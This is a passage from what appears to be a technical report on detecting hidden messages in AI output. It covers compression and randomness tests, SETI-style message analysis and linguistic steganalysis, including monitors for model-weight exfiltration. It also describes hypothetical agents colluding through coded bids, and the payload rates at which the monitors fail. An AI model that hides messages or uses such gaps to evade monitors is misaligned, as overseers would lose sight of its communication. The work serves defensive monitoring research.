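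*Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series* (2008) describes a test that works for any stated baseline distribution π, not just coin flips. It compares the compressed length of a string *x* with −log₂ π(*x*), the length that the baseline implies. The chance of saving *k* bits or more under the baseline is still at most 2^(−*k*). This version can catch a string that is too random. Suppose the baseline describes how an agent normally writes its own 16-character passwords, and it gives a new password a probability of 2^(−150), which implies a length of 150 bits. A plain code that treats 70 characters as equally likely needs only about 98 bits. The saving of 52 bits is overwhelming evidence that the password did not come from the baseline.

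These measurements do not guarantee detection, because a string that fails to compress may still have a kind of order that the compressor cannot use. Ryabko and Monarev tested 100 files from RANDU, a random number generator with well-known faults. At 100,000 bits per file, the compressors RAR and ARJ shrank none of them, while two tests for frequently repeated blocks rejected all 100 as nonrandom. At 500,000 bits, RAR shrank all 100 files and ARJ shrank 99.

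### Language models as compressors

Gzip mainly exploits repeated strings and uneven symbol frequencies. A language model can also use spelling, grammar and subject matter to assign a probability to every possible next token. Arithmetic coding uses those probabilities to compress the text. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part for the actual token, then repeats the process within that part for the next token, and so on through the text. The output is a binary fraction just long enough to identify the final interval.

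A likely token barely narrows the interval, so it adds little to the length. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the total as approximately

−Σ log₂ *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁) bits.

A token with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit to encode, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 takes about 10. Adding up these bit counts gives the length of the compressed file to within about two bits, so a detector doesn't need to produce the file.

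Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla 70B, an older language model from Google DeepMind, compressed Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size, about a quarter the size of gzip's output. Random data grew slightly, to 100.8%. Including the model would make the compressed file about 140 times the size of the original, but that doesn't matter for a significance test because the model was fixed before anyone saw the string being tested. A small model trained only on Wikipedia was a much worse general detector. It more than doubled the size of random data, and that much expansion could easily hide a real pattern.

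Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token. It equals the number of equally likely options that would produce the same uncertainty. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) measured 2.56 nats per token on its texts, which is 3.7 bits and a perplexity of about 13. At three to four characters per token, 3.7 bits is close to Claude Shannon's old estimate of 1 bit per character for printed English.

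High perplexity means only that a particular model gave a text low probability in a particular context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that the code length per character kept falling as the model was given more preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters. It was also noticeably higher for poetry than for Wikipedia. A detector that scores a passage without the conversation before it will therefore overstate the passage's entropy, and the baseline should contain the same kind of writing as the passage. Human prose may be a poor baseline for a model's prose, because *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated less entropy per word in text from language models than in a corpus of American English, though its samples were small enough to make the figures uncertain.

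### Noise that a model writes itself

Fair coin flips are the right baseline for the output of a random number generator, but usually not for a string that a language model wrote token by token, because models are bad at producing random output. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on drawing numbers from 15 statistical distributions. When the models wrote many numbers in one response, the median pass rate was 7%. When each number came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution.

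The security company Irregular found the same weakness in passwords. In its *Vibe Password Generation*, Claude Opus 4.6 received the same request for a password in 50 separate conversations and produced only 30 different ones, one of them 18 times. Password strength calculators gave one of these passwords about 100 bits of entropy, but the character frequencies at each position gave an estimate of 27 bits. The small sample explains some of the gap, since 50 passwords can't show more than 5.6 bits at any position, but it can't explain most of it. GPT-5.2's own token probabilities gave about 20 bits for a 20-character password that appeared to have more than 120, and one character was 99.7% predictable.

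These habits can identify the model. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) asked 237 configurations of 25 models to write random sequences of two symbols. From 32 such answers, a classifier identified the right configuration 77% of the time. At most steps the models strongly favoured one symbol, so sampling added little randomness and the sequences were highly ordered even though they contained no message.

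The way an agent made a string therefore matters as much as the string. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that strong models can produce fairly good random numbers if they use a tool or work through a generator's steps in their reasoning. Irregular found that asking a coding agent to "suggest" a password instead of "generate" one could make it write the password itself rather than use a proper generator. If the tool log shows a call to a generator, fair coin flips are a suitable baseline. Without such a call, a perfectly random string is surprising and needs an explanation.

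### Batteries of randomness tests

A test battery runs many tests on the same string, such as checks of the balance of zeros and ones, the lengths of runs and periodic patterns. The best known comes from NIST, the US standards agency. Richardeau and colleagues used it to measure how random their models' sequences were. On average, the sequences passed 74% of the tests when the symbols were 0 and 1, and 46% when they were other pairs.

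Running many tests raises the chance of a false alarm. The version of the test battery in *FLIPS* has 31 statistics. If each had an independent false-positive rate of 1%, about 27% of random strings would fail at least one test. The statistics aren't independent, so the true figure is hard to calculate. Anyone building a detector should instead measure it by running the whole battery on known random strings of the same length.

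That check can also expose a broken test. At five million bits per file, the "approximate entropy" test in Ryabko and Monarev's experiment rejected 89 of 100 files of good random bits, when about one was expected. Its rejection of all 100 files from the faulty generator is therefore little evidence that it detected the fault. In *Testing the Tests*, Riesinger and Fuß (2025) found imprecise constants and wrong example calculations in NIST's specification, and problems in its reference software. NIST (2022) had already decided to revise the document and to reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators. It also planned to consider support for shorter sequences, which would help with AI logs because suspicious strings in them are often only a few dozen characters long.

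### Lists of numbers

Permutation entropy measures order in the ups and downs of a series of numbers, such as prices, delays or supposedly random samples. It replaces each short run of values with their ranking. *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (2015) gives the example of 9, 7, 1, which becomes the pattern 321. Runs of three have six possible patterns, and permutation entropy is the ordinary entropy of their frequencies. A steadily rising list contains only the pattern 123 and scores 0. Independent draws from any continuous distribution produce all six patterns equally often and score log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. Longer runs can reveal subtler order but need far more data, because runs of seven have 5,040 possible patterns. The measure ignores the size of the numbers, so it will usually miss a message hidden in their final digits.

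The Kolmogorov stochasticity parameter has the opposite blind spot. It compares the share of values at or below each point, *F*ₙ(*x*), with the share that the baseline predicts, *F*(*x*):

λ = √*n* × max |*F*ₙ(*x*) − *F*(*x*)|.

If the largest gap for a list of 100 numbers is 0.18, then λ is 1.8. Random draws from a continuous baseline exceed that only about 0.3% of the time. Gurzadyan and Allahverdyan (2016), in *Non-random structures in universal compression and the Fermi paradox*, propose using λ to look for structure in compressed alien signals. They treat a value below 0.4 as a good sign of randomness, but by the theorem they quote, random draws also score that low only about 0.3% of the time. A very low value more likely means the numbers are spread too evenly, as they might be if a model were trying to look random. Sorting the list doesn't change λ, so it makes sense to use λ alongside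 permutation entropy, which depends on the order of the numbers.

### Order that comes from the format

Compressors add bytes of their own. Gzip attaches at least 18 bytes of header and checksum, so a 16-character password always comes out longer, even if it is the same letter 16 times. Compressors also need enough data to pick up a pattern. When Delétang and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 2,048-byte pieces, gzip's output grew from 32.3% to 48.1% of the original size, even though they counted the header only once. A detector can reduce both problems by joining many short strings from the same source into one file, as long as it joins the control strings in the same way.

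The way a log stores its data can also make random data look ordered. A hexadecimal digit carries at most 4 bits but occupies 8 when stored as text, so a long list of random hexadecimal identifiers compresses to little more than half its size. Hyphens, dates and version numbers in fixed positions make the list compress even further. The detector should remove these fixed parts and convert the rest to raw bits before testing whether they look random.

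Tokens cause a similar problem. One of the models in Scheibner and colleagues' study has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, so a token chosen at random carries 16.6 bits of information. If a log stores each token number in 32 bits, compression can shrink even a random sequence to 52% of its size. Perplexities per token are also hard to compare between models because tokenisers divide text differently, so bits per character are a fairer measure.

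### Which outputs to test

These measurements suit output that has little grammar and a clear baseline:

| Suspect output | Useful measurement | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| A batch of identifiers | Compression after removing the format | Identifiers from the same generator |
| A list of numbers | Permutation entropy and λ | The same model's lists from control runs |
| Padding or filler | Block entropy and compression | The padding that the software normally adds |
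| Garbled text | Cost under a language model | Shuffled copies and garbled text from control runs |

Shuffling the tokens of a garbled text keeps their frequencies but destroys their order. If the language model assigns the original a higher probability than all 999 random shuffles, the conformal p-value is 1 in 1,000. This shows that the order is not arbitrary, which is much weaker than showing that it means something. Lists of numbers raise a separate difficulty because they can pass traits from the model that generated them to a model trained on them.

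A single short identifier usually contains too little data for any of these tests. The tests are also unsuitable for a field that ordinarily holds hashes or encrypted data, however many examples the detector collects, because a hidden encrypted message would have the same statistics as the innocent contents. For such a field, the investigator can do better by recomputing the hash from the file it supposedly describes, or by tracing the value to the program that produced it. Gzip would shrink fluent text by about the usual amount even if a few word choices carried a hidden message, so the detector needs a baseline fine-grained enough to judge each choice.

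## Telling messages from other kinds of order

Order in an AI system's output is not enough to show that it contains a message, because file formats, counters and a model's tendencies also produce order. A pulsar, the spinning remnant of a star, also produces order without a message. Its radio beam sweeps past the Earth at such regular intervals that a recording of the pulses compresses extremely well, which shows that the recording is far from random. Researchers who study animal signals, ancient inscriptions and possible alien broadcasts have proposed several ways to tell a message from other kinds of order.

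### Zipf's law and animal signals

The linguist George Zipf ranked words by how often they occur and found that a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank. If the most common word makes up 6% of a text, the second makes up about 3% and the tenth about 0.6%. A graph of frequency against rank, with both scales logarithmic, is a straight line with a slope of −1.

*Information Theory Applied to Animal Communication Systems* (Hanser, Doyle and colleagues, 2004) proposes this slope as a first check on a possible alien signal. The analyst divides the signal into units, counts how often each occurs, plots frequency against rank and measures the slope. If all units are equally common, the slope is 0. The slope for adult bottlenose dolphins' signals was −0.95, close to that of human languages, while the slope for one type of squirrel monkey call was about −0.6. The slope depends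 on the choice of units. Morse code gives about −0.3 if the analyst counts single dots and dashes instead of groups of them.

The next step is to measure entropy over longer and longer blocks, to see how many earlier signals help predict the next one. Hanser and colleagues report structure across two and probably three signals in dolphins, and across eight or nine words in human language. The SETI Institute describes such measures as a sort of "intelligence filter" for signals from space. As with any block entropy, a short recording makes the source look more structured than it is, because it can contain only a small fraction of the possible blocks. A repertoire of 30 signals allows about 24 million different runs of five.

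*Whale song shows language-like statistical structure* (2025) analysed eight years of humpback whale recordings from New Caledonia, using a method based on how babies find words in speech. The researchers tracked how likely each sound was to follow the one before it, and cut the song wherever that probability dipped. The frequencies of the resulting pieces closely followed the skewed pattern that the Zipf test looks for, which is also found in human languages. But in Hebrew University's *Whale Song Has Structure Similar to Human Language* (2025), Ellen Garland, one of the study's leaders, says that whale song is not a language and lacks semantic meaning. She also leaves open whether the whales notice the pieces.

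Copying may be enough to produce a Zipf-like pattern, in which a few units are very common and most are rare. In *Cultural evolution creates the statistical structure of language*, people played a memory game in which meaningless sequences passed from one player to the next. The sequences developed recurring parts with a skewed, language-like distribution. *Cultural Transmission Promotes the Emergence of Statistical Properties That Support Language Learning* found that copying also led to the tendency described by another of Zipf's laws, that common units are shorter. The correlation between frequency and length was −0.31, about the same as in natural languages, although the task involved no communication.

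Random typing produces a Zipf-like curve too. Suppose a monkey hits 26 letters and a space bar with equal probability, and every space ends a word. Each extra letter makes a particular word 27 times rarer, but there are 26 times as many words of the new length, so the ranks grow about 26-fold. The slope is therefore about

−ln 27 / ln 26 = −1.01.

The curve has steps because all words of the same length are equally likely, but its overall slope almost exactly matches Zipf's law. Hanser and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with dice, where the slope approaches −1 if an analyst combines the results of throwing one, two, three and four dice.

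The test can also miss real communication. *The role of pragmatic mechanisms in referential communication and categorization* describes artificial agents that develop their own messages in a communication game. In the basic version, the agents used almost all their messages about equally often, giving a nearly flat distribution. A Zipf-like curve appeared only when the agents could take context into account. A slope near −1 or near 0 is therefore only weak evidence for or against a message, respectively.

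### The Indus script

The dispute over whether the Indus script is writing is a good test of this kind of reasoning, because nobody knows the answer and both sides have used statistics. Between about 2600 and 1900 BCE, people of the Indus civilisation marked thousands of objects with short rows of signs in what is now Pakistan and northwestern India. In *The Collapse of the Indus-Script Thesis* (2004), Farmer, Sproat and Witzel argued that the signs were not writing and served religious, political and social purposes without recording speech.

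In *Entropic Evidence for Linguistic Structure in the Indus Script* (2009), Rao, Yadav and colleagues measured conditional entropy, the uncertainty about a sign when the one before it is known. They reasoned that words follow each other neither at random nor in a rigid order, so a language should fall between the two extremes. They compared 1,548 lines of Indus text, containing about 7,000 signs, with English, Sanskrit, Old Tamil, Sumerian, DNA, proteins and a computer program. They also made two artificial controls, one in which any sign was equally likely to follow any other and one in which each sign had only one possible successor. The Indus signs fell among the languages, closest to Sumerian and Old Tamil, and far from both controls.

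Sproat's *A Statistical Comparison of Written Language and Nonlinguistic Symbol Systems* (2014) repeated the comparison with real symbol systems that do not record speech, including totem poles, weather forecast icons, barn decorations and kudurrus, which are Mesopotamian boundary stones carved with the symbols of gods. Their conditional entropies were mixed in with those of 14 writing samples. The kudurrus had the highest conditional entropy of all in Sproat's data, although Rao and colleagues had offered them as an example of rigid order.

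Sproat also generated fake Indus texts by drawing each sign at random according to its overall frequency. These texts had no rules about order, yet their conditional entropy was close to that of some real languages. When signs are drawn this way, knowing the previous sign doesn't help predict the next, so the conditional entropy equals the single-sign entropy. That entropy would be 8.7 bits if all 417 signs were equally common, but it is much lower when a few signs are very common. A moderate conditional entropy can therefore come entirely from unequal frequencies.

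Shuffling a sequence of symbols can test whether their order is arbitrary. In *How Non-Linguistic Is the Indus Sign System?*, Nair (2026) measured a conditional entropy of 3.23 bits in 1,916 Indus inscriptions. Shuffling the signs within each inscription 1,000 times raised the average to 4.61 bits, and no shuffle gave a value as low as the original, so the order of the signs is not arbitrary. But the same method gave 3.05 bits for the non-linguistic symbols on kudurrus (Babylonian boundary stones), which shows that ordered symbols need not be language.

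Nair also compared inscription length, repeated phrases, the share of signs that occur only once and how strongly signs are tied to certain positions. Neither of two simulated systems, one heraldic and one administrative, nor any of seven real non-linguistic systems matched the Indus signs on all four properties. The comparison included no known writing systems, so it can't show whether writing would match any better, and Nair leaves the question open.

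Rao's side replied in *Rebuttal of Sproat, Farmer, et al.’s supposed “refutation”* that they had never treated conditional entropy as sufficient proof. They see it as one piece of evidence in a Bayesian argument, along with others such as the signs' arrangement in lines. In *On statistical measures and ancient writing systems* (2015), Rao, Lee and colleagues added that Sproat had misunderstood their approach.

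Evidence can accumulate, but a conditional entropy in the middle range probably adds little to the case that a symbol system is writing. It multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probability in writing systems to its probability in other symbol systems. If, to use invented figures, 90% of writing systems and 80% of other symbol systems fell in that range, the multiplier would be only 1.125. Sproat's mixed results suggest that the true multiplier is close to 1. It seemed much larger in Rao and colleagues' original comparison because their artificial controls represented the extremes, and almost any real symbol system would fall between them. A detector that compares garbled AI output only with coin flips and endless repetition would have the same flaw.

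Sproat found that a different measure separated the two groups better. It is the share of repeated signs in a text that come immediately after the same sign. In the text A A B A C D B, two As and one B are repeats, but only the second A immediately follows its match, so the score is one third. English scored 0.035 and Indus seals scored 0.58, which puts them with the non-linguistic systems. But Sumerian, which is certainly writing, scored 0.67, because Sproat's corpus divided it into very short texts, which leave little room for repeats that are farther apart. For AI output, control samples should therefore be the same length as the suspect ones, or the test may pick up differences in length rather than language.

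### Kolmogorov complexity and the digits of pi

Another approach is to look for the shortest complete description of the data. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints it and stops:

K(*x*) = min { length(*p*) : program *p* prints *x* }.

Changing the programming language changes a string's Kolmogorov complexity, K, by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. A million zeros have very low complexity because a one-line program can print them. Most strings of coin flips have no description much shorter than themselves.

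The digits of pi look random statistically, but their Kolmogorov complexity is low, like that of a string of zeros. Each digit from 0 to 9 appears about a tenth of the time, and an ordinary compressor can't use earlier digits to predict the next. A code that treats all ten digits as equally likely needs about 415,000 bytes to store a million of them, but a program of a few hundred bytes can calculate them all. *Local Compositional Complexity* (Mahon, 2025) gives a smaller example, a formula that turns five prime numbers and seven other numbers into 250 characters of gibberish.

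No program can calculate K for every string, so no search can find every description of this kind, but a detector can still check particular programs. Suppose a log contains 1,000 random-looking bits, and the agent had access to a random number generator that starts from a 32-bit number, called a seed. A computer can try all 4.3 billion seeds. The chance that 1,000 fair coin flips would match the output from any of them is at most 2³² / 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 2⁻⁹⁶⁸, so a match would show that the string came from the generator. If the agent copied the generator's output unchanged, it could choose only the seed, so the payload would be at most 32 bits.

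Encrypted text also has a short description if the original text is compressible and the key is short. The description consists of the compressed original, the key and the program that reproduces the encrypted text from them, so finding it would amount to breaking the cipher.

Even if Kolmogorov complexity (K) were computable, it would not identify messages, because it is highest for noise, very low for a pulsar's signal, and somewhere in between for English.

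### Separating structure from leftover randomness

Medium complexity doesn't show that a string carries a message. Mahon illustrates this with a string of zeros. As someone replaces more of the zeros with coin flips, the string's entropy rises from the minimum to the maximum, passing through every value in between, but the string never means anything.

Mahon proposes to divide the shortest description into two parts and count only one. The first part contains structure, and the second contains whatever details are needed to reproduce the data exactly. For text, the method works like this:

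1. Find pieces of text that occur more than once.
2. Put a piece in a codebook, and replace its occurrences with a short symbol, if this makes the whole description shorter.
3. Repeat until no further replacement saves space.
4. Move all the characters that no codebook entry covers into the leftover part.

The score, called Local Compositional Complexity, is the number of bits in the codebook and in the sequence of symbols that refers to it. The name reflects the assumption that messages consist of small neighbouring parts that combine into larger ones, as letters form words and words form phrases. The results for text were:

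| Text | Structured part (bits) | Leftover part (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 14,637 | 9,394 |
| Five English words in random order | 5,822 | 0 |
| Random characters | 0 | 46,802 |
| A random 10-character string, repeated | 29 | 0 |

German and Irish scored about the same as English. A version of the method for sound gave human speech about 9,400 to 9,700 bits and white noise 273 bits. On text, the method gives low scores to both noise and simple repetition, which neither entropy nor Kolmogorov complexity can do alone.

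The second row of the table shows a weakness. Nobody wrote a message with those five words, but they score 40% as high as English because the choice of each word counts as structure. If agents used the same five words equally often as a code, the score would be about the same. The separation is also less clear outside text. A tuning fork scored about half as high as speech, and images that were half black and half white scored over a third as high as photographs. Mahon does not prove that a high score implies a message.

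The search for repeated pieces is only approximate, so the score can overstate the structure in short strings. In Mahon's worked example, the method describes a string of 55 letters from a three-letter alphabet in 197 bits and counts 163 of them as structure. But a plain code without a codebook needs only about 87 bits. The true score is part of the shortest description, so it can be no more than about 87 bits and may be zero. A detector should therefore calibrate the score on random strings of the same length.

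### Trying different layouts

A stream of bits may be a picture or a table with its rows joined end to end. In 1974, astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope to broadcast a picture as a stream of 1,679 bits. This number is 23 × 73, and the picture appears when the receiver arranges the bits in rows of 23. With a different row length, vertical lines slant or break up.

In *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction*, Zenil, Adams and colleagues (2023) try many possible row lengths and estimate the complexity of each resulting picture. Their preferred estimate divides the picture into small blocks and looks up each block in a table built by running a very large number of tiny programs. A block counts as simple if many of these programs print it. The sum of the block values is the estimate for the whole picture, and the row length with an unusually low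 total is the best candidate.

The Arecibo message produced a clear dip at a width of 23. The dip was still just visible after the researchers replaced 3% of the bits with random ones, which changed about 1.5% of them, but it disappeared with more noise. The method tolerated much more noise after they enlarged each pixel to a six-by-six square, which repeats each bit 36 times. A hidden sender would have good reason to avoid such redundancy. *Non-Random Data Encodes Its Geometric and Topological Dimensions* (Zenil, Abrahão and Ozelim, 2024) extends the search to three dimensions and recovers the layout of a medical scan of a knee.

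Mahon's score also identified the correct Arecibo layout, but by its highest value instead of its lowest. The correct layout shortens the picture's whole description but increases the share of it that is structure. A row length of 22 had the second-highest score because it slants the shapes without destroying them.

In AI output, this method could help analyze an unexplained block of data in a shared file. If the block contains records of equal length, the right row length will line up their fields. The best of several hundred layouts will look unusual by chance, so the detector should run the same search on shuffled copies of the block and compare the lowest value from each. Even a real dip may show only that the data is a table, which is common in innocent files.

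Zenil and colleagues assume that the original message is compressible and that the sender is not trying to deceive the receiver. A hidden message may break both assumptions.

### Epsilon machines

An epsilon machine is the smallest model that predicts a sequence as well as its past allows. The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced the idea in 1989. An analyst groups together all pasts that give the same odds for the future. Each group is called a causal state, and the machine consists of these states and the probabilities of moving between them. Its statistical complexity is the entropy of the states:

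C = −Σ π(*s*) log₂ π(*s*),

where π(*s*) is the share of time the sequence spends in state *s*. This measures how much of the past a predictor must remember.

For a fair coin, the odds of the next flip are the same whatever came before, so there is one state and C is 0. In a second example, an agent's tool log records a 1 for each retry and a 0 for any other call. The agent never retries twice in a row, and after any other call it retries half the time. This source has two states, "just retried" and "did not just retry", which it occupies one third and two thirds of the time, so C is 0.918 bits. The next call is uncertain only in the second state, so the entropy rate is 0.667 bits per call.

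A pulsar that produces one pulse every 1,000 samples has 1,000 states, one for each position in the cycle, so C is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. That is much higher than for the tool log, although the pulsar is completely predictable, so a high C doesn't indicate a message. C is more useful together with the entropy rate, which is zero for a predictable signal like this one. But even a sequence with both memory and uncertainty may come from an ordinary retry rule.

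To build an epsilon machine from data, an analyst has to estimate how likely each symbol is to follow every possible recent history. Two symbols and histories of ten steps give 1,024 cases, but a language model's vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10 billion histories of just two tokens. Epsilon machines are therefore better suited to small sets of possible actions, such as types of tool call, than to text. A state that appears in suspect runs but not in control runs would suggest that the agents are remembering something and responding to it.

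### What carries over to AI output

With long samples of five signals, these methods should give roughly the following results:

| Signal | Shortest description | Structured part by Mahon's method | Causal states an analyst would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | About as long as the signal | About 0 | 1 |
| A pulse every 1,000 samples | Very short | Small | 1,000 |
| Digits of pi | Very short | About 0 | 1 |
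| English | A fraction of its length | Large | Very many |
| Encrypted English | A similar fraction, plus the key and the cipher | About 0 | 1 |

Coin flips and encrypted English differ only in the length of their shortest description, which no general method can calculate.

Fluent text follows Zipf's law, has moderate conditional entropy and contains plenty of structure because it is language. Tests for these properties would therefore all give a positive result whether or not the choice between "soon" and "shortly" carried a hidden message.

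A private convention can be even harder to find. Suppose two bidding agents have agreed that a price ending in 7 means "let me win this round". The 7 has that meaning only because the agents agreed on it. There are no repeated parts to put in a codebook and no rows to line up, and a handful of bids is far too little data to measure a Zipf slope.

Like other SETI methods, these depend on redundancy that agents with a shared key or convention have no reason to add. They are more promising for codes nobody tried to hide, such as a garbled shorthand a model picked up in training. Its recurring pieces could show up in Mahon's codebook, and an investigator could then remove or replace them in later experiments.

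Anomaly detection, a broader idea from SETI, may transfer better. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) recommend looking for anything unusual without first assuming what a signal should look like. An AI developer can do this by comparing suspect output with control runs instead of human language. If agents normally use a few messages far more than the rest, a sudden switch to using all of them equally would be worth investigating, even though a Zipf test would classify the new pattern as noise.

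## Checking fluent text for a hidden payload

A language model's token probabilities can serve as the baseline for each word choice in fluent text. If an agent's choices keep departing from those probabilities over hundreds of words, something other than ordinary sampling may be influencing them.

### How a model picks a token

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The software converts these scores into probabilities. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, give the formula as

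*p*ᵢ = exp(*l*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*l*ⱼ/*T*),

where *l*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is a setting called the temperature. The software may then discard the least likely tokens. It draws one of the rest with a pseudorandom number, adds it to the text and starts again.

Suppose three words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the same scores give 78%, 20% and 2%. A detector that assumes a temperature of 1 will therefore find that innocent text generated at 0.5 uses the most likely word too often.

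### Comparing the choices with the probabilities

A token with probability *p* has a surprisal of −log₂ *p* bits, the same number that determined its length under arithmetic coding. If the software draws tokens honestly, their surprisal will average out to the entropy at each step. The detector can add up the differences and divide by their expected spread:

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ*V*ₜ).

Here *s*ₜ is the surprisal of the token at step *t*, *H*ₜ is the entropy at that step and *V*ₜ is the variance of the surprisal. In a long text with no hidden payload, *z* is usually between −2 and 2.

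In the example with three words, the entropy is 1.30 bits and the standard deviation is 0.81. If an encrypted payload made the agent use the three words equally often, the average surprisal would rise to 1.93 bits. Over 100 such choices, the excess would be about 64 bits. Chance alone would produce a spread of about 8 bits, so *z* would be 7.9. Tokens that are nearly certain, such as "States" after "United", add almost nothing to the excess or the spread.

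This sum misses any change that doesn't affect the average surprisal. If "soon" and "shortly" are equally likely and an agent always writes "soon", every choice still has the expected surprisal. A second check can catch this by laying the candidates' probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, always in the same order, and marking a random point within the chosen token's stretch. If the agent samples honestly, these points spread evenly, and Kolmogorov's λ can test whether they are too bunched. Neither check can find a payload that leaves all the probabilities exactly as they were.

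Rinberg and colleagues also describe a much cruder check, which flags messages whose overall perplexity is unusually high. It takes little compute, but a sender can hide information in a message while keeping its overall perplexity normal.

### Replaying the random draws

A company that runs the model can do more than compare probabilities if it records the seed for the pseudorandom numbers. A trusted machine can then rerun the prompt with that seed and check whether each token is the one the software should have drawn.

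Rinberg and colleagues designed this check to detect a tampered server that hides stolen model weights in its answers. They estimate that, for one 30-billion-parameter model, it cuts the leakable information to less than 0.5% and slows the theft at least 200-fold. They give the false-positive rate as below 10⁻² in their abstract but as 10⁻²%, a hundred times lower, in their list of contributions.

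Replays are not exact, because small numerical differences between machines can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) measured this on four models in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. In responses with no hidden payload, only 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens failed to match, but between 41% and 87% of responses contained at least one mismatch. An alarm that goes off at any mismatch would therefore raise too many false alarms to be useful.

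Their monitor also looks at how close the tie was, since a mismatch between two tokens with a large gap is harder to blank on numerical noise. It measures how often innocent responses contain mismatches at each of seven gap sizes, then keeps a running total of evidence for each size, as described earlier. For example, if mismatches of one size occur in at most 10% of innocent responses, a response containing one can multiply the evidence for that size by up to 5.5, and a response without one can at worst halve it. The monitor raises an alarm when the average of the seven totals reaches 200.

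When the tampering hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token and the attacker did not know the seed, the monitor raised an alarm after a median of 6 to 14 responses, depending on the model. It raised none on innocent streams of 250 responses. The 1,000 streams for each test drew on the same pool of responses, so they amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent trials. The team also tested an alarm that goes off at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' thresholds class as dangerous. It went off on nearly every innocent stream and on none of these tampered ones. Rinberg and colleagues had not said how to combine tokens over time, so this is evidence against the simple alarm rule rather than against their scores.

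The monitor did worse against an attacker who knew the seed and hid fewer bits per token. It caught every stream from one model at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 responses, but none at 0.030 bits per token from another model, whose innocent output was noisier. With responses of about 280 tokens, 0.030 bits per token adds up to roughly 2,000 bits over 250 responses, which is far too little to steal a model but enough for hundreds of the one-to-three-bit agreements in Ghanem's procurement example.

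A clean replay rules out a server that tampered with the sampling, but not a model that is colluding with another agent. A model that has learned a code will write the same coded text on the trusted machine, so every token will match. Rinberg and colleagues say that their scheme does not cover a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour.

### Detectors trained on examples

Most work on linguistic steganalysis, the branch that deals with text, compares texts with and without payloads and does not assume access to the sender's model. The simplest detectors combine hand-picked statistics, such as average surprisal. Others are neural networks that learn their own features from the words, and the newest adapt a large language model to the task. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, reviewed 60 neural detectors published since 2019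 and found only five that suit large language models.

In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested a detector on 160 answers of about 64 or 256 tokens, written by two language models, and on versions of these answers with hidden payloads. Two smaller models scored each text with the prompt visible. The detector combined 17 chosen statistics, including average surprisal, its variance, the share of very unlikely tokens and the disagreement between the two scoring models. It was always tested on topics absent from its training data. A separate scanner looked for invisible characters.

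For 104 answers that had all three kinds of payload, the results were:

| Payload | AUROC | Caught at about 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| One bit in every token | 0.986 | 51 of 104 |
| One to four bits in synonyms | 0.725 | 1 of 104 |
| Eight bits in invisible characters | 1.000 | 104 of 104 |

Invisible characters are so easy to find that any monitor should check for them first. At one bit per token, the detector had an AUROC of 0.986 but still missed half the payloads at the strict threshold, which shows that AUROC can overstate how well a detector works. For the synonyms, the detector flagged one text with a payload and one clean text, so a flag was no evidence of a payload.

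With a looser threshold, automatically rewriting the flagged texts destroyed 72 of the 104 synonym payloads, but the detector also flagged 35 of the 104 clean answers. A flag at that threshold only about doubles the odds that a text contains a payload. Training a separate detector on synonym payloads alone barely helped, raising the AUROC to 0.74 on a slightly larger set. These payloads were probably hard to detect mainly because a few altered words in an answer of 64 or 256 tokens leave very little evidence.

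Neural detectors can score much higher. In *A Character-based Diffusion Embedding Algorithm for Enhancing the Generation Quality* (2025), one trained classifier had a detection success rate above 90% on text from each of five hiding schemes. The paper's own scheme, one of the five, had the best perplexity, so a payload can be easy to detect even in text that a language model scores as natural. But in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), which tested a scheme designed to preserve the text-generating model's probabilities, two detectors built on the language models BERT and RoBERTa were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Three people who judged 250 texts with payloads and 250 without also struggled to tell them apart.

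The standard benchmarks may make detectors look better than they are. According to Yan and colleagues, 46 of the 60 detectors were tested on a collection of tweets, 43 on film reviews and 31 on news articles. Researchers usually take sentences from these collections as the innocent examples, then give a language model the opening words and have it write the examples with payloads. Because people wrote most of the innocent examples, a classifier could score well by recognising machine writing. That would be useless for monitoring agents, whose text is all machine-written. In many experiments, the text with a payload also stops abruptly once the message is complete, which is another clue that has little to do with word choice. A fair test would compare text with and without a payload from the same model, using the same prompts and lengths.

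A detector may also fail when the hiding scheme or the subject changes. *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis* (2024) trained detectors based on language models on one hiding scheme and tested them on two others, then repeated the test across different collections of text. These detectors did better than older ones, but the paper still calls the change of text a significant challenge. Detectors of AI-written text have a similar weakness. Xia, Stańczak and Roth's *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* notes that they are very accurate on familiar material but often do poorly on new prompts, models and subjects. For monitoring agents, a detector's accuracy on schemes left out of its training is therefore more relevant than its accuracy on schemes it was trained on.

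### Watermarks and the advantage of a key

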